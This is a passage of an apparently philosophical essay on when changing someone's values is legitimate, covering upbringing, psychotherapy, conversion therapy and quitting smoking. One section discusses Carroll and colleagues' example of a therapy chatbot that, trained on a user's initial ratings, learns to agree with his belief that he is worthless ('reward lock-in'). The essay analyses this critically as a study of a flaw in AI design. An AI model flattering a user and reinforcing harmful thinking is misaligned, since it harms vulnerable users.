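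He thinks that some norms have a sound justification. People live together in groups, are roughly equal in strength, have limited sympathy for one another, and want more than there is to go round, so cooperation is always liable to break down. Everyone therefore has reason to want everyone to accept basic norms, such as those against killing, stealing and lying and in favour of fairness, keeping promises and helping people in need. A teacher who has a good argument can rely on it instead of bypassing pupils' reason, but one who wants pupils to be certain about something controversial has no such argument and has to rely on authority, repetition or fear.

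This condemns Ruth's school, and it also counts against textbooks that present contested claims about markets and democracy as settled. But Hand clears Nell's parents by limiting indoctrination to beliefs, and the same limit also clears people who don't deserve it. Suppose Ruth's school dropped its doctrines and used songs, uniforms and public shaming to instill an intense loyalty without any particular beliefs. By Hand's definition, it would no longer be indoctrinating her. He could correctly reply that no sound argument supports a norm of loyalty to the movement. But that is an objection to what the school teaches, while the four tests are about how people come to have their values.

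### The capacity to revise

Locke, Feinberg and Hand together suggest repairing the process test by asking whether an upbringing builds the capacity to revise what it teaches. This capacity includes knowing that other people live differently and being able to weigh reasons and bear the discomfort of changing one's mind. The repaired test can be applied without finding an uninfluenced child or consulting a four-year-old. It also allows for habits and even some benign manipulation. Nell's parents pass if they answer her questions as she gets older, while Ruth's teachers fail because they punish her for asking questions. The reformed school, with its songs and shaming, would also fail if it left Ruth unable to imagine leaving.

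None of the three studies measured this capacity. A child who has become more trusting may or may not have become less critical, and students who think better of their government may still be able to follow an argument against it. The trials show that adults can change what young people value, but not how easily the young people could later reverse the change.

Parents may also worry that the criterion is too demanding, because they don't want Nell to grow up ready to talk herself into cruelty. But a person can be able to reconsider a norm without being inclined to drop it, and if Hand is right about the basic norms, someone who examines them carefully will usually keep them.

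Traditional upbringings are a harder case. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for three fathers from Amish communities who had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The fathers believed high school would draw the children away from their faith and their community. The Court thought that another year or two of school would add little, and that the practical training the Amish gave their children prepared them well for adult life. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court was deciding the children's future and that only one of them had testified about her own views. Feinberg similarly worried that an education which fits a child for only one way of life leaves the child unable to choose others.

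In some respects the Amish meet the repaired criterion better than this suggests, and in others worse. Their children learn to read, write and calculate, and can see how their neighbours live. They decide whether to accept baptism when they are nearly grown up or older, and those who leave before baptism are generally not formally shunned. But by then they have missed years of schooling that most jobs require, and almost everyone they love is inside the community.

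Pluralists reply that the criterion is not neutral, because insisting that every child learn to stand back from her upbringing favours the kind of life that academics tend to lead. The political philosopher William Galston argued in *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995) that a liberal state should protect different ways of life, including those that don't prize self-examination. An Amish mother might add that she is teaching her daughter to be at home in a faith, and that someone who regards it as one option among many has already partly left it.

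This is a good objection to requiring parents to encourage doubt, but a much weaker one to requiring them to leave doubt possible. Galston himself insists that people must be able to leave their communities, and he later explains that this requires knowledge of the alternatives, the ability to assess them, freedom from the kind of psychological hold that brainwashing creates, and the skills to live elsewhere. Together, these make up most of the capacity to revise. How much of that capacity a child needs is still in dispute, but a minimum threshold seems more defensible than a demand for as much as possible. Nell's parents would easily meet such a threshold, but Ruth's school would not. Many Amish families would probably meet it, though leaving school at 14 may not give a child enough skills to live elsewhere.

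## Psychotherapy: changing what a patient wants, with consent

Psychotherapy treats distress such as depression, anxiety or an eating disorder mainly through conversation. It can be a hard case for the four tests even though an adult patient, unlike Nell, arrives with preferences of her own, asks for help and agrees to a particular treatment. Patients often leave wanting things they did not want when they agreed, and in some illnesses treatment aims to change the preferences they arrived with.

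### From intake to discharge

Marta is a hospital pharmacist who has been depressed for most of a year. At intake she tells her therapist she wants her energy back so that she can work sixty hours a week again and win promotion to head of her department. He proposes twenty weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they will examine the thoughts that come with her low moods and she will try different ways of acting. He describes the alternatives, including medication, warns her that some patients feel worse before they feel better, and tells her she can stop at any time. She signs the consent form.

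By the fourth session, the patient and her therapist have found a rule she lives by, that a day without an achievement is a day wasted. He asks what she would say to a colleague who lived by it. For homework she leaves work at five twice a week and writes down what goes wrong, and she finds that very little does. By the twelfth session she is sleeping properly and seeing her sister again. At discharge she is no longer depressed, and she has withdrawn her application for the promotion because she would rather have her evenings. She is glad she withdrew it, though at intake she would have called it giving up.

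Marta consented to a method, its known risks, and the aim of relieving her depression. She could have foreseen that she and her therapist would question her standards, and a careful therapist might have added that people sometimes change their minds about work or relationships in therapy. But he could not have told her which of her preferences would change. Even with a perfect forecast, she would have judged the result by standards she was about to lose. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that when an experience will change a person's preferences in ways she can't grasp beforehand, she can't choose it by working out how much she will like the result. Paul suggests that she can still choose it to discover who she will become. Daniel did something like this with jazz, but Marta went to therapy only to get her old life back.

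The patient's consent is stronger because she renewed it every week and nothing forced her to come back. But by the twelfth session, she already cared somewhat less about the promotion when she decided whether to return. A series of small steps, each acceptable at the time, can lead somewhere a person would have refused to go at the start. Elsa also kept going back to her meetings. Renewed consent therefore matters only to the extent that the person is able to leave, an ability that therapy normally preserves and Elsa's cult wore away.

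### A chatbot that serves the patient's first preferences

One could try to protect Marta's earlier self by judging everything the therapist does by the preferences she had at intake. Carroll and colleagues show what might go wrong with an example about a therapy chatbot and a user named Charlie. The developers first learn what Charlie currently likes and dislikes, and then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximize

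$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the chatbot does, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows. The reward $R_{\theta_0}$ is how highly Charlie, in his initial state of mind $\theta_0$, rates that step. The subscript stays at zero throughout, so the reward is based on Charlie's initial preferences in every conversation.

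Suppose Charlie thinks that any mistake at work proves he is worthless. At first, he rates a chatbot's reply 1 if it agrees with him and −1 if it questions the thought. By these initial ratings, twenty agreeing replies score 20 and twenty questioning replies score −20, so a chatbot trained to maximize the total learns to agree. Being questioned might have led Charlie to rate such replies 2 instead, but the total doesn't include those later ratings. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this kind of chatbot would encourage Charlie's unhealthy thinking even if he would inevitably have come to doubt it. They call the general problem "reward lock-in".

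How bad the problem is depends on what the developers ask. Marta disliked her homework but wanted to recover, and Charlie may feel the same way about being questioned. A chatbot that gave enough weight to his wish to recover might question him after all. So the example is partly a warning against collecting a patient's reactions to single replies while ignoring his meta-preferences. Taking meta-preferences into account won't solve the problem for a patient who doesn't want to recover or doesn't think she is ill.

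Developers can also take the standard from someone other than the patient. The developers of the chatbot Therabot, for example, trained it on therapeutic conversations written by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

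The waiting list provides the baseline that the natural-trajectory test needs, and its drop of 2.6 illustrates that depression often eases without treatment. For participants at risk of an eating disorder, the researchers measured worry about weight and shape, which is closer to a measure of what someone cares about. It fell by 9.8 points with Therabot and 1.7 without. On the natural-trajectory test, this larger departure from the baseline makes the chatbot more suspect, although the participants had signed up for such a change and therapy is usually meant to produce one. The researchers did not measure whether the participants' other values had changed, or whether those values had moved toward those of the experts who wrote the conversations.

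### Steering with the patient's own reasons

Marta's therapist never told her to work less. He asked questions and she supplied the answers, but a therapist can steer a patient a long way by choosing which questions to ask. This makes it less clear that his method passes the process test, though it still looks like a clear pass compared with treatments that bypass reason altogether.

Motivational interviewing uses this deliberately. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick designed it for people in two minds about changing, such as a heavy drinker who worries about his liver but enjoys the pub. If the counsellor argues for cutting down, the drinker tends to defend his drinking, and may talk himself further into it. So the counsellor asks what worries him about his drinking, or how his life might be better in a year if he drank less. Miller and Rollnick call statements in favour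 of changing "change talk" and statements in favour of staying the same "sustain talk". When the drinker says that his daughter has started to notice, the counsellor repeats the thought back to him and asks for more. When he says that all his friends drink, the counsellor acknowledges it without arguing or dwelling on it. Later the counsellor gathers the drinker's reasons for change into a short summary and asks what he would like to do.

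The technique does affect what people say. In *Chasing Change Talk* (2010), Glynn and Moyers had counsellors talk to students who were concerned about their drinking. Within each session, the counsellors alternated between drawing out change talk and examining the drinking neutrally. The students produced more change talk when the counsellors were trying to draw it out.

Every reason in the summary is the drinker's own, and he can reject the summary or walk out. But he also had reasons to go on drinking, and the counsellor chose which reasons to repeat to him. The summary passes the bypassing version of the process test, but it is less clear whether it passes Ammann's version, which depends on who is driving the change. It would pass more easily if the drinker had come because he wanted to cut down than if a court had sent him.

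Miller and Rollnick recognise this danger and advise counsellors to stay neutral on decisions where they should not favour either outcome, such as whether to have a child or donate a kidney. The counsellor should explore both sides with equal care and not selectively encourage either one. A common method is the decisional balance, in which the person lists the pros and cons of each option. Miller and Rose reviewed the evidence on this method in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015) and concluded that when people are undecided about a change, going through the pros and cons tends to weaken their commitment to making it. They therefore recommend the method for neutral counselling and advise against it when the aim is change. If they are right, a drinker who is undecided about quitting and receives neutral counselling is somewhat more likely to go on drinking, so the counsellor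 can't avoid influencing him by staying neutral.

The rule also requires someone to decide which choices call for neutrality. Marta had come to her therapist for help with depression, so he had good grounds not to be neutral about her sleep and her self-contempt. Whether she should run a department was her own business. But he could hardly question her belief that a day without achievement is wasted without also affecting her ambition, which partly depended on that belief.

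Some evidence suggests that patients pick up their therapists' values. David Rosenthal's *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955) compared the views of twelve patients and their therapists on sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment. Patients who improved tended to move toward their therapists' values, while those who did not improve tended to move away. The sample was very small, but later researchers found similar patterns often enough that the effect became known as value convergence.

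The later studies also raise doubts about what it means when patients' values move closer to their therapists'. T. A. Kelly's review, *The Role of Values in Psychotherapy* (1990), found that this convergence went with improvement mainly when the therapists rated the improvement. Therapists may think that patients who come to agree with them are doing well. People who recover from depression may also come to care more about friendship and less about punishing themselves, and therapists, who are mostly not depressed, may already have those priorities. Patient and therapist would then converge without either influencing the other. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare each patient's values with those of her own therapist and of therapists she had never met.

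The psychologist Alan Tjeltveit proposed a compromise in *The Ethics of Value Conversion in Psychotherapy* (1986). Therapists can't avoid promoting values that bear on mental health, but they should try not to convert patients to their moral, religious or political views. The boundary is hard to draw, as with Marta's ambition, but it gives a therapist a reason to check his influence. If his patients keep leaving their churches or their husbands, he ought to wonder whether he is converting them to his own views rather than treating them.

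### When illness disqualifies the earlier self

Marta's view of a promotion changed during therapy, and most people would go by her later view. She was depressed when she started, but she could understand her options, and nobody had to overrule her. By contrast, patients with anorexia nervosa may starve themselves until their lives are in danger while insisting that they don't need treatment, and relatives and doctors often pressure them into going to hospital.

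*Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission* (Guarda and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 139 patients with eating disorders when they entered a specialist programme at Johns Hopkins and again two weeks later. All the adults were formally voluntary patients, and parents had admitted the minors. On admission, 46 patients did not agree that they needed to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of them agreed. Adults changed their minds much more often (17 of 30) than minors (3 of 16).

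This is some evidence of later endorsement, but it is weaker than it first appears. Of the 46 patients who did not agree at first, 26 still did not agree later. Patients answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 3 as not agreeing and a 4 as agreeing, so moving from undecided to mildly convinced counted as a change of mind. Across all 139 patients, the average rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. The patients who changed their minds were also still in treatment, where the staff decided who could move on to day care, partly by judging their progress.

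A study of general psychiatric patients avoids one of these problems. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports interviews with 433 patients after admission and second interviews with 270 of them after discharge, when no one had any legal power to make them accept treatment. According to Guarda and colleagues, 52 percent of those who had first thought they didn't need to be in hospital now thought they had needed it.

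In both studies, patients' sense of having been coerced did not fade. Guarda and colleagues add that, according to earlier research, most involuntary psychiatric patients are not grateful for their detention, though they come to think it was justified and helped them. *Eating Disorders and Coercion*, an editorial published alongside their study, is more optimistic, describing patients who offer a "grudging or overt" thank-you. Either way, like Elsa once she is out of the cult, a patient can approve of the result and still object to how others brought it about.

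It isn't clear how much of the change in these patients was a change in what they wanted. "I need to be in hospital" is partly a belief about the facts. A patient who learns that her heart is failing may agree to treatment and still want above all to be thin. But when Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia for *Competence to Refuse Treatment in Anorexia Nervosa* (2003), most did well on a standard test of the ability to understand and reason about treatment. Some still said that being thin mattered more to them than avoiding death or disability. If a doctor may overrule these patients, the reason can't be that they misunderstood or reasoned badly.

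Tan and colleagues suggest that the problem may be with the values themselves, which the illness has changed. On this view, the illness is comparable to a manipulator. It gave the patient a preference she might not otherwise have had, through a process that had little to do with reasons, and that preference now makes her defend the illness. Guarda and colleagues mention, as one possible cause of the early changes of mind, that patients think differently once they are no longer starving. If so, we have an independent reason to trust the patient's later judgment, since she is better fed, and her approval counts for more than Elsa's.

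The argument is still dangerous, because almost any unwelcome preference can look like a symptom to someone who dislikes it. The editorial lists the usual criteria for involuntary care as a psychiatric disorder, a substantial risk of death, and a patient who doesn't recognize that she needs treatment. The last criterion is weak by itself, since a patient who was right to refuse would also meet it. Illness seems to disqualify a patient's preference before treatment only when there is evidence of impairment apart from that preference. Starvation is such evidence, and so is a sharp break with what the patient wanted before she fell ill. The argument is much weaker for a forty-year-old who has had anorexia since she was twelve, because she may have no adult preferences from before the illness to consult.

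A therapist who thinks that a patient's refusal of treatment is a symptom may be right, but he should not be the one to decide, because he is judging his own offer and benefits if the refusal is set aside. Roughly for this reason, many legal systems give the decision to a court or tribunal, or require a second doctor's opinion. Patients can also decide for themselves in advance. For example, someone with recurrent mania can write instructions while she is well, telling her doctors to treat her next time even if she objects. This doesn't help at a first admission, when there are usually no such instructions.

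### Treatments that may depend on not knowing

Marta's therapist could explain everything he was doing and the therapy would still work. Some other techniques seem more likely to fail if the therapist explains them. In a paradoxical instruction, the therapist tells a patient to do the thing she is trying to stop. For example, he might tell a woman who can't sleep to lie in bed and try to stay awake. If she obeys, she gives up the anxious effort to fall asleep that helped keep her awake.

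Explaining a paradoxical instruction to the patient need not ruin it. Ascher and Turner, in *A Comparison of Two Methods for the Administration of Paradoxical Intention* (1980), gave some people with insomnia the real rationale and others a cover story. Those who got the real one did better. The instruction to stay awake works through the patient's cooperation, and cooperating is easier if she knows the reason for it. Other paradoxical instructions work through defiance. A therapist might tell a rebellious teenager that he is probably not ready to stop quarrelling with his father, hoping that he will stop to prove the therapist wrong. If the therapist explained this, the teenager would have nothing to defy. Only the first technique passes the test of hypothetical disclosure, though most textbooks would put both under the same heading.

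Placebos may not need deception to work, though they used to seem the obvious example of a treatment that does. For *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues gave 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome either no treatment or pills that they openly described as inert. They told the patients that placebos had produced real improvement in earlier trials. After three weeks, 59 percent of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 percent of the others. The patients knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so some of the difference may reflect disappointment or a wish to please. In a trial of 262 patients published in 2021, Lembo and colleagues found that open placebos did about as well as the usual concealed ones.

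These trials studied stomach pain, not values, but they are relevant to the disclosure test because they show that people can be wrong about which influences need to be hidden. A therapist who believes he must hide a technique should first try explaining it.

*Between Reason and Coercion*, by the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby (2012), bears on how much a therapist should explain. She argues that influence can work by means other than argument without violating autonomy. She asks whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person knows that someone is influencing them and how, and what they think, or would think, of being influenced that way in that setting. She also considers the relationship, including what the person could reasonably expect from it and what the influencer owes them.

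A patient in motivational interviewing knows that the therapist is trying to help her change, but she may not realize that he is choosing which of her reasons to repeat back to her. Some patients wouldn't mind this and others would feel tricked, so by Blumenthal-Barby's standard the same session could be fine for one and objectionable for another. The technique is also harder to justify in a therapist than in a salesman. Customers expect a salesman to steer them, while patients tell a therapist things they have told nobody else because they trust him not to exploit them.

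### Conversion therapy

Conversion therapy is treatment that aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. In the past it included electric shocks, but some of it now consists only of talking. Suppose Sam is sixteen, attracted to other boys, and devoted to a church that teaches it is a sin to act on this attraction. He asks a counsellor to help him stop feeling the attraction. She tells him exactly what she will try and that he can leave whenever he likes.

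Sam's case seems to do well on the tests. He endorses the change beforehand, the counsellor has declared her aim, and she influences him through conversation, which he can stop. But the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1322* (2026) records that the main American associations of psychologists, psychiatrists, paediatricians and counsellors regard such efforts as harmful and ineffective.

Their objection starts with the evidence that the treatment doesn't work. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried a risk of harm, including depression and suicidality. It also acknowledged that there was too little sound research to say how common the harm was. Later surveys have found correlations between such efforts and harm. Blosnich and colleagues (2020), in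 *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts, Adverse Childhood Experiences, and Suicide Ideation and Attempt Among Sexual Minority Adults*, used data on 1,518 American adults. The 7 percent who had been through such efforts had nearly twice the odds of having considered suicide, even after the researchers allowed for other childhood adversity.

That study can't establish that the efforts caused the suicidal thoughts, because distressed people may be more likely to seek this kind of help or to have families who insist on it. About four in five of those affected had also received it from a religious leader, so the results are weaker evidence about licensed counsellors who only talk. The evidence that conversion therapy fails is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much harm talk-only conversion therapy does. But if a treatment is unlikely to help, a moderate risk of serious harm is enough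 reason not to offer it, particularly to a minor.

Defenders reply that the choice belongs to the client. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, told the courts that she begins without predetermined goals and asks her clients for theirs. Some are content with their sexuality and want help with something else, while others want to reduce unwanted attractions. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, the second group disown a first-order desire. Defenders argue that a counsellor who refuses to help them puts her own view of their sexuality above theirs. A devout client may also regard his faith as more central to who he is than his attractions, and it isn't obvious that a therapist is entitled to correct him.

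This argument has some force for an informed adult but less for Sam, whose wish to change may come from fear of losing his parents and his church. If it does, his endorsement has the same weakness as Elsa's, since the people pressing him to change also shaped his view of whether he should. Other people have also shaped many gay teenagers who accept themselves, so this can't settle the question. A stronger objection to the defence is that Sam can't give informed consent to a change that the counsellor has little reason to think she can bring about. To meet a serious standard of disclosure, she would have to tell him that the professional associations think the treatment will fail and may hurt him.

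Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors in 2019, and Chiles, a counsellor, sued. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with her. They held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, discriminated based on viewpoint, because it let her help a client accept his orientation but not change it. Lower courts therefore had to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The ruling concerned free speech and did not find the therapy safe or effective. It left the ban on physical techniques in place.

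The U.S. Supreme Court's majority made two arguments that bear on who may overrule a patient. It noted that malpractice law sometimes lets patients consent to treatment that departs from the accepted standard of care, while Colorado's law did not. It also argued that, on Colorado's reasoning, a state could have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients when the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. This is a serious warning for anyone who wants a profession to decide which preferences are symptoms. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the case was about medical care. Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that she argued Chiles only had to meet the same standard of care as every other licensed professional in the state.

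The case went back to the lower courts. In early June, with both sides' agreement, a judge barred Colorado from enforcing the ban against Chiles while the case continues, according to Colorado Politics' *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules* (2026). One appeals judge, who thought Chiles should win outright, wrote that any scientific evidence that speech-only therapy by licensed professionals endangers minors would probably have emerged by then.

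Justice Kagan had suggested that a viewpoint-neutral law would pose a harder question, and Colorado has since passed a law meant to be neutral, which took effect in July 2026. It defines conversion therapy as trying to direct a patient toward any "predetermined" sexual orientation or gender identity, or to reduce attraction to people of a particular sex. It exempts counselling that is neutral about the outcome. The legal advocacy group NCLR (2026) argues that the law now regulates substandard conduct and no longer targets a viewpoint, though the courts may disagree.

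The law also lets former patients sue licensed professionals for injuries at any time, on the ground that many people recognize the harm only years or decades later. This delay complicates the endorsement test, because anyone who relies on later approval has to say how much later. The patients at Johns Hopkins changed their minds within two weeks, but Sam might leave therapy grateful at seventeen and be appalled at thirty.

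The rule against predetermined outcomes closely resembles Miller and Rollnick's rule of neutrality, and it identifies a real difference between Sam's counselling and Marta's. Marta's therapist did not know at intake what she would want at discharge, whereas Sam and his counsellor have agreed from the first session on what would count as success. But it matters who chooses the outcome, and Chiles can say that her clients set the goal and she only helps them reach it. A fixed goal also can't be wrong in itself, because an eating-disorder ward decides in advance that its patients should eat. The ward has good evidence that eating will keep them alive, while Sam's counsellor has no comparable evidence for what she offers, and none of the four tests, as they stand, requires it.

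## Quitting smoking: removing a desire the smoker disowns

Like Sam, many smokers want to lose a desire they disown, but the medical case for helping them is much stronger than it is for Sam. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports that smoking kills nearly half of lifetime smokers, and that people who quit before 45 can regain the decade of life they may have lost to smoking.

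Leila and Hugo each smoke twenty cigarettes a day. Leila wishes she didn't crave them, while Hugo loves smoking and is glad that he does. They resemble two drug addicts in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, but his craving moves him to take it anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his desire for the drug ever stopped moving him to act, he would do whatever it took to get it back, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Frankfurt also imagined a "wanton" addict, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

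Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express who they are. A treatment that removed the craving would give Leila, an unwilling addict, the desires she wants to have, but it would take from Hugo, a willing one, a desire he has made his own. Someone who knew only how many cigarettes they smoked couldn't tell which of them was the willing addict.

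Surveys suggest that many more smokers are like Leila than like Hugo. In a telephone survey of over 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, about 90 percent agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started (Fong et al. 2004, *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*). When Nayak and colleagues asked American smokers a similar question online and allowed "don't know" as an answer, 71.5 percent said they would not start again, about 21 percent didn't know, and about 8 percent said they would.

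Smokers who regret starting don't necessarily disown their desire to smoke. They can wish they had never learned to like smoking and still not want to give it up now that they do. But only 13 percent of the smokers in the American survey had no desire to quit, so people like Hugo are probably a small minority.

### A baseline that favours smoking

Without help, Leila will probably go on smoking. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6 percent of smokers who try to quit succeed. A treatment that frees her from the craving is therefore suspect under the natural-trajectory test, while an ineffective one passes. Under this test, the effective treatment is equally suspect for Hugo, although he wants to keep his craving.

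Tobacco companies had also influenced where Leila was heading. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that American tobacco companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years about the dangers of smoking. CNNMoney (2006) quotes her as writing that they had "manipulated the use of nicotine so as to increase and perpetuate addiction". They had also misled smokers about "light" and low-tar cigarettes to discourage them from quitting. But she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court later upheld her main findings.

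Suppose Leila meant to quit in 1995 but switched to light cigarettes because tobacco companies had misled her into believing they were safer. Her present craving is then partly a result of that deception. If we take continued smoking as the baseline, we count the companies' influence as part of her own development and only the later attempt to undo it as interference. The same could happen with any influence that lasts long enough for its effects to be in place when someone sets the baseline.

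A better baseline would be how Leila's preferences would have developed if the companies had told the truth, but we can't tell from the ruling what that would be for any particular smoker. Leila might have quit in 1995, or never started, or smoked anyway because her friends did, and the companies had deceived her friends too. Even this baseline would not be enough, because someone who grew his own tobacco and had never been misled could be just as addicted as Leila and just as eager to stop.

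### Six ways to stop

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial in the Philippines that used information, frightening pictures and money. A bank's marketers approached 2,000 smokers on the island of Mindanao and gave all of them a pamphlet on the dangers of smoking and a sheet of tips for quitting. Some also got a pocket-sized card with a picture, such as a blackened lung, and a caption about the harm. Nearly everyone accepted the card, but a year later only 6 percent said they were actively using it, and the researchers found no significant effect on quitting.

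The bank offered 781 other smokers a deposit contract. A smoker who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar, and could add money but not withdraw it for six months. In most cases a collector came by every week. At the end the smoker took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if the smoker passed and gave it to charity otherwise. Eighty-three people, or 11 percent, signed. On average they deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

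At six months, 29 of the 83 passed. The researchers gave more weight to a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which about 9 to 15 percent passed. The ranges are wide partly because around 40 percent of the smokers never took the test, so the results depend on assumptions about them. The researchers also had an interest in the idea, since Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

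A deposit contract doesn't remove the smoker's craving, but it gives them a reason to resist it. One woman who signed one worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. Fear of losing her savings kept her from smoking while the contract ran, but she later relapsed and was soon smoking about twenty a day. Others may go without cigarettes long enough to lose the habit and much of the desire.

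Like the contract, a cigarette tax raises the cost of smoking without changing the craving. But Leila can decline a contract, whereas she and Hugo both have to pay the tax if they smoke. Her wish to quit doesn't show that she approves of the tax, since she may want help quitting but resent being taxed.

Medication acts on the craving itself. Nicotine patches and the drug varenicline can ease withdrawal, though *The Interactions between Smoking and Sleep* notes that they may disturb sleep. Giné and colleagues say that nicotine replacement has generally had smaller effects in trials than their contract had on those who signed, but the trials involved different populations. A patch gives Leila no reason to stop smoking, but it makes it easier for her to act on the reasons she already has. Locke's drunkard needed the same help when he set off for the tavern. Leila also puts on each patch herself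 and can choose not to use the next one.

A person who is asleep has no such control. For *Olfactory Aversive Conditioning during Sleep Reduces Cigarette-Smoking Behavior* (2014), Arzi, Holtzman and colleagues recruited 66 smokers who wanted to quit. In the main experiment, they repeatedly released the smell of cigarettes together with a very unpleasant smell while participants slept. This is aversive conditioning, which trains someone to dislike a thing by pairing it with something unpleasant. Participants kept a diary of how many cigarettes they smoked during the week before and the week after.

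Smokers who had smelled the pairs in stage 2 sleep, a fairly light stage without rapid eye movements, cut their smoking by 34 percent on average. Those conditioned in rapid eye movement sleep cut theirs by 12 percent. The same pairing had no significant effect on people who were awake. Sleepers smoked significantly less after paired smells than after the unpleasant smells alone or the two kinds unpaired. The participants did not remember smelling anything, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Behavioral Changes Seen after Sleep Learning*.

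The effect lasted several days, but the diaries could not show whether it lasted longer. Participants reported their own smoking, and their reductions varied widely. They smoked less but may not have wanted cigarettes any less. A related method did not reduce craving in *Exposure to Olfactory Alcohol Cues During Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep*, in which patients dependent on alcohol were exposed to its smell as they slept, not paired with an unpleasant smell.

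Some smokers lose the urge to smoke because of a brain injury. In *Damage to the Insula Disrupts Addiction to Cigarette Smoking*, Naqvi, Rudrauf and colleagues (2007) compared 19 smokers who had damage to the insula, a region involved in conscious urges, with 50 who had damage elsewhere in the brain. Medical News Today reports that 12 of the 19 stopped smoking at once and had no further urge to smoke. Scientific American reports that insula damage made quitting this easily 136 times as likely, but a group of 19 is too small to support such an exact figure. A later review, *The Insula*, reports about a fivefold difference in quitting of any kind and mentions that some patients relapse.

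The table applies the tests to a smoker like Leila, who wants to quit and has agreed to whatever she was able to refuse.

| Route | Natural trajectory | Endorsement | Process | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and information | Suspect if it works | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tax | Suspect if it works | Unclear: she may want to quit but oppose the tax | Mixed: she still decides, but can't opt out | Pass |
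| Deposit contract | Suspect | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Medication | Suspect | Pass | Mixed: it acts on the craving, but she can stop taking it | Pass |
| Sleep conditioning at her request | Suspect | Pass | Fail: it bypasses her reason | Pass, if she knows the plan |
| Damage to the insula | Suspect | At most approval of the result | Fail | Nobody to disclose anything |

### Permission to bypass reason

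The volunteers in the sleep experiment wanted to quit and gave written consent. During the conditioning, they could neither think about it nor resist it. If bypassing someone's reason is enough for manipulation, the researchers manipulated the volunteers, but hardly anyone would say so. Beth, the brainwashed professor in Mele's example, had not agreed to be changed, which seems to be why her case is so much worse.

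One explanation is that the volunteers' reasoning did play a part, but before the conditioning began. Suppose Leila considers her options and chooses conditioning as a tool to change herself, much as she might set an alarm clock to get out of bed. If the process starts with her decision, it includes her reasoning and passes the process test. But then any process a person knowingly agreed to would also pass, and the process test would add little to the endorsement test.

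It seems better to use the process test to decide whether an influence needs permission, and the endorsement test to decide whether the person gave it. Omar's aunt didn't need his permission to argue with him about meat, because he could argue back, but she would have needed it to hold something foul-smelling under his nose while he slept.

Permission doesn't excuse everything, though. If Elsa had signed a form before her first meeting allowing the cult to use any drugs and techniques to deepen her love of jazz, most people would object just as strongly to what followed. The form sets no limit on what the cult may do to her, whereas Leila agrees to the weakening of one desire by one method. The cult's drugs also damage Elsa's ability to change her mind, while Leila wakes up with her judgment intact and can refuse a second night.

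How much Leila needs to know depends on how lasting the change is. In a commentary on the sleep study, Cellini and Parma (2015) warn that such conditioning might have unexpected effects on other behaviour, such as stronger food cravings. That uncertainty may be tolerable if the effect fades within weeks. It would be much harder to accept if a surgeon were to destroy part of Leila's insula, even if she begged him to. Of the 83 smokers who signed the deposit contract, 54 failed the six-month test, which shows how badly people can misjudge what they are agreeing to. Those smokers lost some money, but Leila could not reverse the surgery.

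She might also wake at three in the morning, want a cigarette and tell the researchers to stop. They could say that her considered wish is still to quit and that she is objecting only because of the craving. But unlike the guest at the silent retreat, she never agreed to let anyone overrule her later, so they ought to stop. The deposit contract avoids this problem because a client can smoke whenever she likes and loses only her money.

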